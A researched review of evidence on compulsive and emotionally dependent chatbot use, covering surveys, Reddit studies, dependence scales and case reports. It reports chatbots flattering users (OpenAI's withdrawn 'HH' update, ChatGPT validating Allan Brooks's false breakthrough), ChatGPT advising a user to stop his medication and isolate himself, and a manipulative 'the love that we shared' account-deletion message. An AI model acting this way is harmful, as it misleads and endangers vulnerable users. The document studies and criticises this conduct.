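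Similarly, in a survey of 4,076 users, power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Users who did showed more emotional signs in their conversations. Heavy use and emotional use therefore overlap, but someone can talk to ChatGPT a lot without becoming attached to it.

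Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over time, which few studies of real conversations have done. For those with at least 14 days of use, they measured whether the share of conversations with each emotional sign rose or fell. The share stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. This is some evidence that heavy use doesn't normally become more emotional.

It is weaker evidence about escalation, because the researchers tracked the emotional content of conversations rather than how far people exceeded the time they meant to spend. They also selected people after a day of unusually heavy use. If such days tend to be emotional, emotional content would decline somewhat afterward even if people's habits stayed the same. Where emotional signs did increase, the researchers could not tell from the records whether the chatbot or an event in the person's life caused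 the increase.

### How many users show signs of attachment

In October 2025, OpenAI published a broader estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

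Small errors could change this figure greatly. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are attached in this way, and OpenAI's system detects 8 of them but also wrongly flags 7 of the other 9,990. OpenAI would then report 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%, and nearly half of those people would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The figure also covers a single week, so the number of people affected at some point in a year could be much higher.

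Moore and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional, including requests for support, advice and companionship. They also cite an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Both figures are far higher than 0.15%, but someone who asks for advice after a bad day is not necessarily attached to the chatbot. The first is also a share of conversations, while the second is a share of all British adults, including those who do not use chatbots.

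OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut by about 80% the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance. For example, when a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT to talking to people, the model should encourage them to keep up their human relationships. The figure measures the chatbot's replies, not whether users became less attached or spent less time talking to it.

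### The April 2025 update

Companies can give different versions of a chatbot to random groups of users, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and that it also made them more likely to return daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI later explained that the checks a model had to pass before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the opinion of a few expert testers and good results from users, and it went with the user results.

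OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Users preferred HH in testing but hated it after its release. The people who complained publicly may not have been typical of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Flattery may also be pleasant in a few conversations but tiresome once people recognise the pattern. Averages can also hide why people return. If the share of users returning each day rises from 60% to 61%, the company cannot tell from that figure whether the additional people had more work to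 do or had begun to confide in the chatbot every night.

The episode is the best evidence from a real product that the metrics companies use to measure success can favour a sycophantic chatbot, although HH also differed in ways other than flattery. OpenAI defends return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is fair, since people do return to useful tools, but companies cannot tell from the number of visits whether people came back because the chatbot was useful or because it flattered them.

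OpenAI withdrew HH, but the replacement, a version from late March, was also too sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day that spring and summer. GPT-5 was safer, but by October the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that it was not connecting with users. A memo linked to this message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

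### Break reminders

After their study with MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst, OpenAI's safety researchers proposed nudging people in very long conversations to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

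OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a way of "keeping you in control of your time". Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*, describes how users are told they have been chatting for a while and asked whether this is a good time to stop. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared.

Unlike New York's notices that a companion chatbot is not human, a break reminder gives users information they may lack, because someone absorbed in a conversation can lose track of time. But the reminder is easy to dismiss. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several stronger designs from earlier research on other technology. One is a dialog that interrupts people after 20 minutes and makes them choose whether to leave or continue. Another gradually obscures the screen after prolonged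 unintended use, which gives people time to finish.

Shorter sessions would not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's commercial goals. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that the company says it measures success by return visits, not session length. This is only partly reassuring, because HH did well on return visits. If Ines stopped at midnight after a reminder but came back at breakfast, OpenAI would count another visit, and her total time might not fall.

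To find out whether reminders work, OpenAI would have to randomly assign some users to receive them and others not to, then compare total hours over several weeks as well as session length. Comparing use before and after the reminders began in August 2025 would not be enough, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that month. The company could also ask people at the start of a session how long they mean to stay. This would help distinguish a programmer who dismisses the reminder to finish a task as planned from someone who meant to stop an hour ago, whom the reminder is intended to help.

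## Surveys and users' own reports of compulsive use

Chat logs do not record what users intended, so researchers studying whether people have lost control of their chatbot use have to ask them or read what they have written about it.

Much of this research treats compulsive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a drug. In 2005 the psychologist Mark Griffiths described six components of such addictions. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), alters their mood (mood modification) and interferes with the rest of their life (conflict). The person needs more of it to get the same effect (tolerance), feels bad without it (withdrawal) and fails when they try to cut down (relapse).

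### Reddit posts about chatbot addiction

Shen and colleagues looked for these components in posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and April 2025. They found the forums by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". Three coders then read 794 entries. At first they often disagreed about entries that discussed addiction only in general terms, so they kept only the 334 in which people described their own problem.

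Of these, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. Salience appeared in 109, conflict in 63, relapse in 45 and withdrawal in 38. Only about 13% of all the entries described relapse, meaning a failed attempt to cut down, although a short comment may leave out a lot.

One entry closely fits the description of escalation. The writer began using Character.AI while stuck in an isolating job and continued after leaving it. They often resolved to stop for the night, then noticed that hours had passed. They slept badly, read less, and deleted and reinstalled the app several times.

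Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in its usual form. Some people spent more time chatting, but the clearer change was that they used chatbots for more things, as Ines did, such as several stories at once or new kinds of emotional support.

The reports resemble addiction partly because the researchers sorted them by the components of addiction. People may also have learned the vocabulary of addiction from the forums. One person dreamed of relapsing and losing a streak of days without chatbots. But the researchers did not find ordinary tolerance, one of the components they looked for.

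The entries can't show how common these problems are. The same 334 might appear if one user in a hundred had lost control and few of them posted about it, or if one in ten thousand had lost control and most of them posted. Another Reddit study, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found that about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but this figure can't show prevalence either, because the researchers collected the discussion by searching for words related to flattery. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment does cover all its users, though attachment is not the same as loss of control.

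### The "AI Genie"

Shen and colleagues argue that these problems share a central cause, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon: users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Topics and characters are practically limitless, users can adjust the replies to their taste, and they only have to type.

A chatbot can be attractive because it takes little effort, even when it is not the best company. Suppose Ines gets 5 units of benefit from talking to a friend, but it takes her 4 units of effort because she has to arrange a time and listen to the friend's problems too. Talking to the chatbot gives her only 3 units of benefit but takes half a unit of effort. After subtracting effort, she gains 2.5 units from the chatbot and 1 from the friend.

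Unlike the slot-machine account, this explanation does not depend on unpredictable rewards. But every user of the same chatbot has the same genie, so the genie alone cannot explain why some people lose control and most do not.

### Three patterns and the four mechanisms

Shen and colleagues identified three patterns of addictive use. They could assign 224 of the entries to a pattern, and chose the main one where two overlapped. They did not test the four mechanisms, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of what users wrote.

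| Pattern | Entries | Most common reasons for use | Mechanisms that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Interacting with admired characters (30), escaping from real life (22) | Unpredictable rewards, and perhaps investment in stories |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | An intimate relationship (33) | Anthropomorphism, together with the chatbot's agreeableness |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Seeking information (6) | Unpredictable rewards |

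People in the roleplay group became immersed in fictional worlds, often with characters from television. One person described thinking constantly about how to continue the countless stories they had begun. A scene can turn out dull or thrilling, so unpredictable rewards may matter here. An unfinished story also gives users a reason to return, but wanting to know what happens next is not a sunk cost effect.

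Escape from stress fits none of the four mechanisms. Psychologists call it negative reinforcement, meaning people repeat a behaviour because it removes something unpleasant. Many of the roleplayers seem to have had a related problem already. Of the 45 roleplay entries that mentioned personal circumstances, 22 described maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. One of these users said the daydreaming was an old problem that Character.AI had made far more intense.

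The companion pattern fits anthropomorphism best. People described chatbots as partners, friends or family, and 23 of the 40 entries that mentioned personal circumstances mentioned loneliness. Of the 37 that named a design feature, 13 named agreeableness. One person with low self-esteem got hooked on being complimented at any hour. But three people valued their chatbot because it was not human and they could vent to it without hurting anyone. People can therefore become emotionally reliant on a chatbot without treating it as a person.

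The third pattern is endless question-and-answer, which people sometimes justify to themselves as productive. One person wrote that AI search had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube, and blamed the unmatched variety of new responses. This is one person's theory, though it resembles the slot-machine account. Only 13 entries fit the pattern, perhaps because people who can't stop asking questions are less likely to call it an addiction.

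Sexual content appeared in 23 entries, but Shen and colleagues did not treat it as a fourth pattern because it was not strongly linked to any one of the three.

Confirmation bias and sunk cost are hard to find in these accounts. The researchers coded eleven reasons for use, and none was having one's beliefs confirmed or not wanting to waste past effort. This is weak evidence against both mechanisms, because people may not notice them in themselves, and someone who thinks a chatbot has confirmed a great discovery is unlikely to post about being addicted.

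### Trying to stop

People who try to delete their Character.AI account may see a message warning that they will lose everything, including their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". A company should warn users that they will lose their chats, but the words "love" and "we" also suggest that someone will miss the user. The message combines anthropomorphism with a reminder of what the user has built up. One Reddit user called it manipulative and thought it would make children reconsider at the last moment. Shen and colleagues had no data on how many people changed their minds after reading it.

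In 79 entries, people said whether a way of cutting down had helped. The most common way was to use the chatbot less or stop, often by deleting the app or account. Of the 28 people who tried this, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not.

Replacing the chatbot worked better for roleplayers. Some wrote stories, drew, played games or joined roleplay groups with other people, while others took up hobbies. People said this had helped in 18 of 19 such entries. One person advised choosing a hobby that matches the roleplay, so someone whose characters were chefs might take up cooking.

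Spending more time with other people seemed to help the companion group. All four people in that group who tried it said it had helped, while all three roleplayers who tried it said it had not. If the strategy worked equally well for both groups, a split this clean would occur by chance 1 time in 35. But the researchers compared several strategies across several groups, which makes a chance result more likely. People may also be more likely to post about successes than about failed attempts. Shen and colleagues identified no strategy that worked especially well for endless question-and-answer.

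The researchers also suggest reminding users that a chatbot is not human, according to *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a summary by their university, UBC. Their data give some reason to doubt that this would help. One person in the companion group wrote that the hardest part was knowing it wasn't real but being too used to it to stop.

### How dependence scales work

Questionnaires can reach people who would never post on a recovery forum. Researchers usually write statements about chatbot use based on the components of addiction, or adapt them from an existing scale for social media or smartphones. Respondents rate how much each statement applies to them, and the researchers add up the ratings.

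Two examples are the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, by Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues, and the AI Dependence Scale, by Shunsen Huang and colleagues, both published in 2024. Milton and colleagues gave questions adapted from both scales, and from a related measure of AI addiction, to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The table paraphrases some of these questions and shows how a person without a problem might agree with them.

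| Component | Statement | Who might agree without having a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thoughts about chatbots constantly linger in my mind | A programmer who is building a product with one |
| Mood modification | I turn to chatbots to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Someone who asks for help with a confusing tax form |
| Withdrawal | I feel uneasy, anxious or upset when I can't use chatbots | Someone who loses access an hour before a deadline |
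| Relapse | I have tried to spend less time on chatbots but failed | Someone whose employer then required them to use one |
| Conflict | Chatbots sometimes interfere with my work, studies or social life | Someone who once lost an afternoon to a chatbot's bad advice |

Another statement, about becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot, separated people who called themselves dependent from the others more clearly than most statements did, even though absorption can also be part of productive work. On a four-point scale, the typical answer was 3 among those who called themselves dependent and 1 among the others.

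Discomfort at losing access to a chatbot is particularly ambiguous. Some researchers interpret it as a sign of an emotional bond, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use. But a person can also be upset because they have lost something useful, as they might be about losing their car keys. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool.

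Adding up the answers can hide the symptoms that matter most. The American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder require any five of nine symptoms within a year. A person could qualify through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and lying about their gaming, without losing control or suffering serious harm. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder instead centres on impaired control, giving gaming priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) similarly questions social media scales because they turn criteria for drug problems into a single total score.

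Some scales measure attachment to AI rather than compulsive use. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale distinguishes emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. Someone could score highly on closeness and still be able to limit their use.

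### Young adults who call themselves dependent

In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the 74 people who called themselves dependent on chatbots did not score as dependent, and even tended to disagree that they relied on chatbots too much. If scales count too many people as dependent, we might have expected them to include most of this group.

When the researchers asked about behaviour linked to dependence, they pointed out that some dependence, such as needing glasses to see, is not negative. Participants may therefore have said they depended on a chatbot without feeling addicted to it. In their written answers, they associated dependence with using a chatbot habitually or to save time, and with handing over their learning, decisions or emotional problems. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship.

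People who described themselves as dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not significantly longer. A warning that appears after three hours of continuous use would therefore miss most of what they described.

People who called themselves dependent also agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to make life easier, which fits the "minimal effort" part of the AI Genie. Of 15 design features, only validation of users' thoughts and feelings met the researchers' threshold for a difference between the groups. Those who called themselves dependent typically said this validation somewhat increased their use, while the others said it had no effect.

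Validation stood out less than this suggests. Its correlation with self-described dependence was 0.35, compared with 0.33 for reminders to use the chatbot and 0.31 for human-like behaviour. The correlation for the predictability of replies was only 0.15. This gives little support to the slot-machine account, although people may not know which features keep them coming back.

Saving effort could also escalate use in a way the four mechanisms don't cover. One programmer had noticed their coding skills weakening as they spent more time reviewing the chatbot's code and less time writing their own. Others doubted that they could manage without help. If people practise less, they may become less able or less confident, and so need the chatbot more. Stopping would then be harder, because they would have to relearn what they had forgotten. But Milton and colleagues only asked people whether they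 felt their abilities were declining, and did not test them.

### Loneliness as cause or consequence

Surveys often find that people who report problematic use are also lonely or anxious about relationships. If a survey questions each person only once, researchers cannot tell which came first.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which problematic use statistically linked longer sessions to greater loneliness. This result doesn't show whether long sessions led to loneliness or loneliness led to long sessions. Suppose session length had a correlation of 0.5 with problematic use, and problematic use had a correlation of 0.4 with loneliness. If long sessions led to problematic use, which then made people lonely, the correlation between session length and loneliness should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It should also be 0.20 if loneliness led to problematic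 use, which then lengthened sessions.

Both may happen. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that a meta-analysis of 21 papers found links in both directions.

Recruitment can also create misleading patterns. In another survey, people who rated their relationship with Replika more highly showed more signs of dependence, such as withdrawal. The researchers recruited the 123 participants from social media groups for companion chatbots. People who tried Replika and lost interest would rarely have been in those groups, so the survey is weak evidence of how often a good experience leads to dependence.

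In a survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, people who worried about rejection in relationships reported more problematic use, especially if they tended to attribute human qualities to AI. Anthropomorphism may make some people more vulnerable, but heavy use might also make a chatbot seem more human, as longer exposure seemed to do in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

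### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They point out that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, and that researchers had already produced at least four ChatGPT addiction scales, all modelled on criteria for drug problems. They argue that calling the behaviour an addiction requires convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and difficulty functioning in daily life, which they did not find in existing research. They warn that a premature label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

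*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that reached a similar conclusion. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderately supported by the chatbot, but neither figure measures whether they could stop using it.

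The review also conflicts with De Freitas's view that users of companion chatbots show true attachment. But it was not exhaustive, and the reviewers had to recheck their selection later because the original search records had been lost. It also covers work only up to 2025, before Shen and colleagues published their study.

Shen and colleagues accept that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as an illness, but argue that failing to diagnose real problems is also harmful. They cite the reports of conflict and relapse as the concrete evidence of harm that critics thought was missing. Yoon told UBC that AI addiction is a growing problem, although it is not yet a clinical diagnosis. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also support the behavioural addiction framework. They draw on early clinical observations and argue that compulsive chatbot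 use could worsen the condition of people vulnerable to psychosis.

The two sides disagree more about whether anyone has shown addiction than about what would count as it. The Reddit posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and suffer as a result, but much weaker evidence of a distinct disorder, because no clinician examined the writers. Someone with maladaptive daydreaming or depression may have an older problem that a chatbot makes worse. That person still needs help, but treating the chatbot use alone might not be enough.

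*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* suggests using "engagement" as the general term and reserving "dependence" for cases of impaired control or harm. By this standard, Ines's nightly conversations and her affection for the chatbot would not be enough to call her dependent. It would matter more if she had tried to stop for a week and failed, or if she was making mistakes at work because she slept too little. A doctor or a friend could ask her about both without first deciding whether chatbot addiction is a disorder.

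## Case reports: technically skilled and sceptical users

Several well-known accounts of intense chatbot use come from programmers or from people who doubted the chatbot from the start, even though someone who knows how a language model works might seem less likely than Ines to become attached to one or believe its flattery. Being sceptical doesn't make someone an expert, and some of the people often cited as proof that expertise gives no protection had very little of it.

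### An engineer and a character called Charlotte

In January 2023 a software engineer published a pseudonymous account of falling in love with a chatbot character within days. He had worked in technology for more than ten years, ran a small startup and had studied AI safety for a few years. He thought of language models as "stupid autocompletes". When he read that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, considered one sentient, he assumed Lemoine did not understand how it worked.

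He created the character, Charlotte, on Character.AI with one line of instructions describing her as an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities, that offered a "girlfriend experience". He expected crude flirtation that would soon bore him. Instead, the character discussed identity and free will, and answered his sarcasm with its own. He talked to it for hours without a break and missed it when he stopped.

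The beginning of his account fits the unpredictable-reward explanation. Chatbots had mostly seemed bland or wrong to him, until one gave an answer so good that he laughed. Later, when a reply from Charlotte made no sense, he regenerated it until he got a better one. This resembles pulling a slot machine's lever, but it also gave him too favourable an impression of the character. If one reply in five is witty, someone who generates four and keeps the best will get a witty one 59% of the time, and may not notice how much their own selection raised the rate.

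The engineer soon felt that he was talking to a person, although he still knew it was a program. He resolved the conflict by theorising that Charlotte was a character running on the model, rather than the model itself, just as his own personality ran on his brain, so either both of them existed or neither did. He drew on his technical knowledge to make this argument. It also looks like confirmation bias, because he was searching for reasons to trust the feeling rather than for a test that might count against it.

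Charlotte kept forgetting things because the model could take in only a limited amount of text. The engineer first pasted in summaries of earlier conversations. Then he planned to study language models more seriously, build one with a better memory and train it on his saved chats. Few users could have made such a plan. The plan is an investment in Eyal's Hook model, but not a clear case of sunk cost, since he wanted better conversations in future and did not mention justifying the hours already spent.

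The attachment broke when he restarted the chat with the same instructions and got a different character. This time Charlotte talked like an escort at the end of a shift and described how to manipulate people's emotions. He asked her to factor a four-digit number only after this shock, though he could have done so on the first evening, and her answer was obviously wrong. When a reader objected that he had let the chatbot's contradictions pass, he replied that he had wanted a relaxing conversation, not a formal test, and had given it plenty of leeway.

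He was also depressed after a bad year and had just come out of a relationship, so loneliness may explain his attachment just as well as any feature of the chatbot.

### Lemoine, Brooks and Torres

Lemoine's job at Google included testing a language model, LaMDA, for prejudiced language. In 2022 he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, and Google rejected the claim and dismissed him. Lemoine said his belief rested on his religious convictions, so his engineering skill may have had little bearing on it. Knowing how a model computes the next word does not settle what would make something conscious. His case is also better evidence of anthropomorphism than of escalation, because talking to LaMDA was part of his work.

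Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, was a sceptic but not an expert. He had not finished high school and, according to *Man vs. Machine* by the journalist Anthony Milton (2026), had no training in computer science. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in DT Next, reports that he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025, about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply.

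It began when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Within days he believed he had founded a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments.

Brooks had doubts throughout. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and pointed out that he had no high school diploma. ChatGPT reassured him and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who had no formal education. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all.

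These checks could have made Brooks more confident without giving him any evidence. If he assumed that a false theory would fail each check half the time and a true one would always pass, ten reassuring answers would multiply his odds of being right by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But if ChatGPT was going to reassure him either way, its answers should not have changed those odds at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, used the company's own tools to examine one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the tools detected unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and flattery about Brooks's uniqueness in 91%.

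Brooks also looked for other opinions. He sent screenshots to four friends, but they were no better able to judge the mathematics and became excited too. He then asked Google's Gemini a question he later realised was leading, and it told him that such a discovery would put him among history's greatest minds. Almost all the experts he contacted ignored him. Their silence troubled him, and he eventually asked Gemini again, framing the question as a neutral hypothetical. It replied that the chance of the discovery being real was close to zero.

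When the Times gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the conversation and asked for the next reply, both supported the supposed breakthrough much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new chat and asking a neutral question therefore seem to have mattered more than switching to Gemini.

Several of the four mechanisms appear in Brooks's story. He named the chatbot Lawrence, after a butler he had long joked about hiring, and trusted it over his own brother. The chatbot kept confirming his ideas, and each day brought a new invention or threat. Sunk cost is harder to find. He paid $20 a month for a subscription, but that is a reasonable expense for someone who expects an idea to earn millions.

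Specialists disagreed about Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and the therapist he saw afterwards did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) reports that Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he stopped taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine and cut himself off from friends and family.

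The blogger John Gruber (2025) objects that someone taking these drugs was probably not entirely stable beforehand, and that Torres brought up the simulation himself. These objections make ChatGPT's contribution harder to judge, but they don't show that Torres would have come to the same harm without it. Torres's work also gave him no obvious expertise in AI, so Anthony Tan is a better example of a technically skilled user. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that Tan, a 26-year-old software developer, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after conversations with ChatGPT left him with a belief similar to Torres's.

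### Interviews and reports of harm

In November 2025, researchers at Stanford began interviewing people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes the first nine interviews. Participants often started with practical or creative work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Their topics included coding, cryptography and quantum physics, though developing a theory of quantum physics with a chatbot is not evidence of expertise in physics. Several participants came to regard the chatbot as an intellectual authority.

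The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), describes one participant who refused to stop using chatbots because "I'm too productive with them." Using a chatbot for work makes it harder to quit, because the person has to keep opening the program that caused the trouble, whereas a gambler can stay out of casinos. Another participant tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

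*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, 95 of them about the writer's own experience. Of those 95 people, 24 had used the chatbot for work or education, and 52 had already received a psychiatric diagnosis. Compulsive use appeared in 13% of all the accounts. Because these people chose to report harm, the figures cannot show how common such harm is. They do suggest that earlier illness is an important alternative explanation for the harm, although many of the accounts mention none.

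Some users describe the attraction in terms of dopamine. James, a man from upstate New York, had used ChatGPT much like a search engine before he became convinced that it was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he says he "got dopamine from every prompt". A reward from every prompt fits constant affirmation better than the occasional payouts of a slot machine.

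### Compulsive work with coding agents

Since 2025 many programmers have worked by instructing coding agents and checking the results, sometimes without reading the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Some say they find it hard to stop. Armin Ronacher, a well-known developer, wrote in his January 2026 post *Agent Psychosis* that many programmers had become addicted and barely slept. He had spent two months building tools with Claude and hardly used many of them.

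Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) gives more examples. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who coined the term "vibe coding", said he spent 16 hours a day directing agents. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, once stayed up for 19 hours. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, slept badly for months and eventually needed medication. Some of them spoke of "psychosis", by which they seem to have meant intense preoccupation rather than a psychiatric illness.

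Rousseau compared agents to slot machines because they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail badly. The comparison fits agents better than ordinary chat, since an agent may finish an hour's work in minutes or produce something useless.

Rachel Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, extends the comparison to slot machines that play a winning tune even when the player loses money, for example by betting 20 cents and getting 15 back. Thomas, who works at an AI company and uses AI every day, suggests that a lot of new code can have a similar effect, because its faults may not appear for weeks. This is an argument by analogy, though it is consistent with Ronacher's pile of unused tools.

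Karpathy describes something closer to a sunk cost. He pays a monthly fee for a fixed allowance of AI use, and when some is left near the end of the month, he feels nervous and hurries to use it up. Arkes and Blumer's theatregoers may have felt a similar pressure to use their tickets. But Karpathy says he does it to keep up with everyone else, which is a concern about the future rather than about money already spent.

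Agents may also remove the usual stopping points. In LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), the technical lead Rebecca Koniahgari points out that programmers used to stop when they got stuck, had to wait for a colleague's review or ran out of energy. With an agent there is always an immediate next step. The article also mentions research showing more code submitted at night and at weekends. This is weak evidence of compulsion, since an agent can submit code while its user does something else, and Axios notes that programmers worked through the night long before AI.

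One small laboratory study gives some reason to doubt that agents are especially exciting to use. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 11 people during two 20-minute sessions, one with an agent that edited files itself and one with an assistant that mostly left the editing to the user. They measured the difference in alpha waves between the left and right of the forehead, which they interpret as a sign of how motivated someone is to engage with an activity. With the agent, this measure stayed near neutral, even when people worked on their own projects, and mental load was if anything higher.

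If agents were strongly rewarding, we might have expected more sign of motivation. But the result for people using an agent on their own project comes from only three of the five participants, because the headset failed to record a usable signal from the other two. The participants also worked for only twenty minutes in a laboratory, which is very different from spending a night building something they have long wanted.

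Surveys suggest that many developers simply like working this way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said they made coding more enjoyable, although supervising them could be demanding. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 73.7% named over-dependence as a challenge, and one interviewee admitted to becoming more dependent and sometimes submitting AI-written code without adequate review. These results don't show how many people work longer than they intend to.

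### How fast developers think they are

A programmer who overestimates how much an agent helps has a reason to keep using it even when it is wasting time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared perceived and actual speed in a randomised trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

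Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. For a task that would take two hours without AI, a developer would believe they had finished in 96 minutes when they had taken 143.

Intermittent success could produce this kind of error. Suppose ten tasks would each take an hour without AI. With AI, three take 15 minutes and seven take 95, so the average rises to 71 minutes. If a programmer remembers each quick success three times as readily as each slow task, the average will seem to be 50 minutes, and AI will seem to have saved 17% of the time. But the trial did not test this explanation. Developers may also have found the work less tiring with AI and thought this meant they were working faster.

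The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time needed by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

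Few people would volunteer for an extra 18 hours of work, so that reluctance need not be a sign of withdrawal. The developers' dependence on AI could be a sensible response to a useful tool. But the first trial shows that experienced people can misjudge how useful a tool is, which makes it harder for them to tell when they should stop using it.

### Why knowing how it works may not help

Social responses to chatbots may be partly automatic. The engineer felt that Charlotte was a person even though he knew it was not, and many participants in the trials of human-like chatbots became attached although they knew what they were talking to. Knowledge can still weaken the feeling for some people. One reader of the engineer's account had compared many alternative replies and found that they gave the same character incompatible pasts, which destroyed the illusion. The engineer had seen alternative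 replies too, but explained them away by reasoning that he would also have turned out differently in other circumstances.

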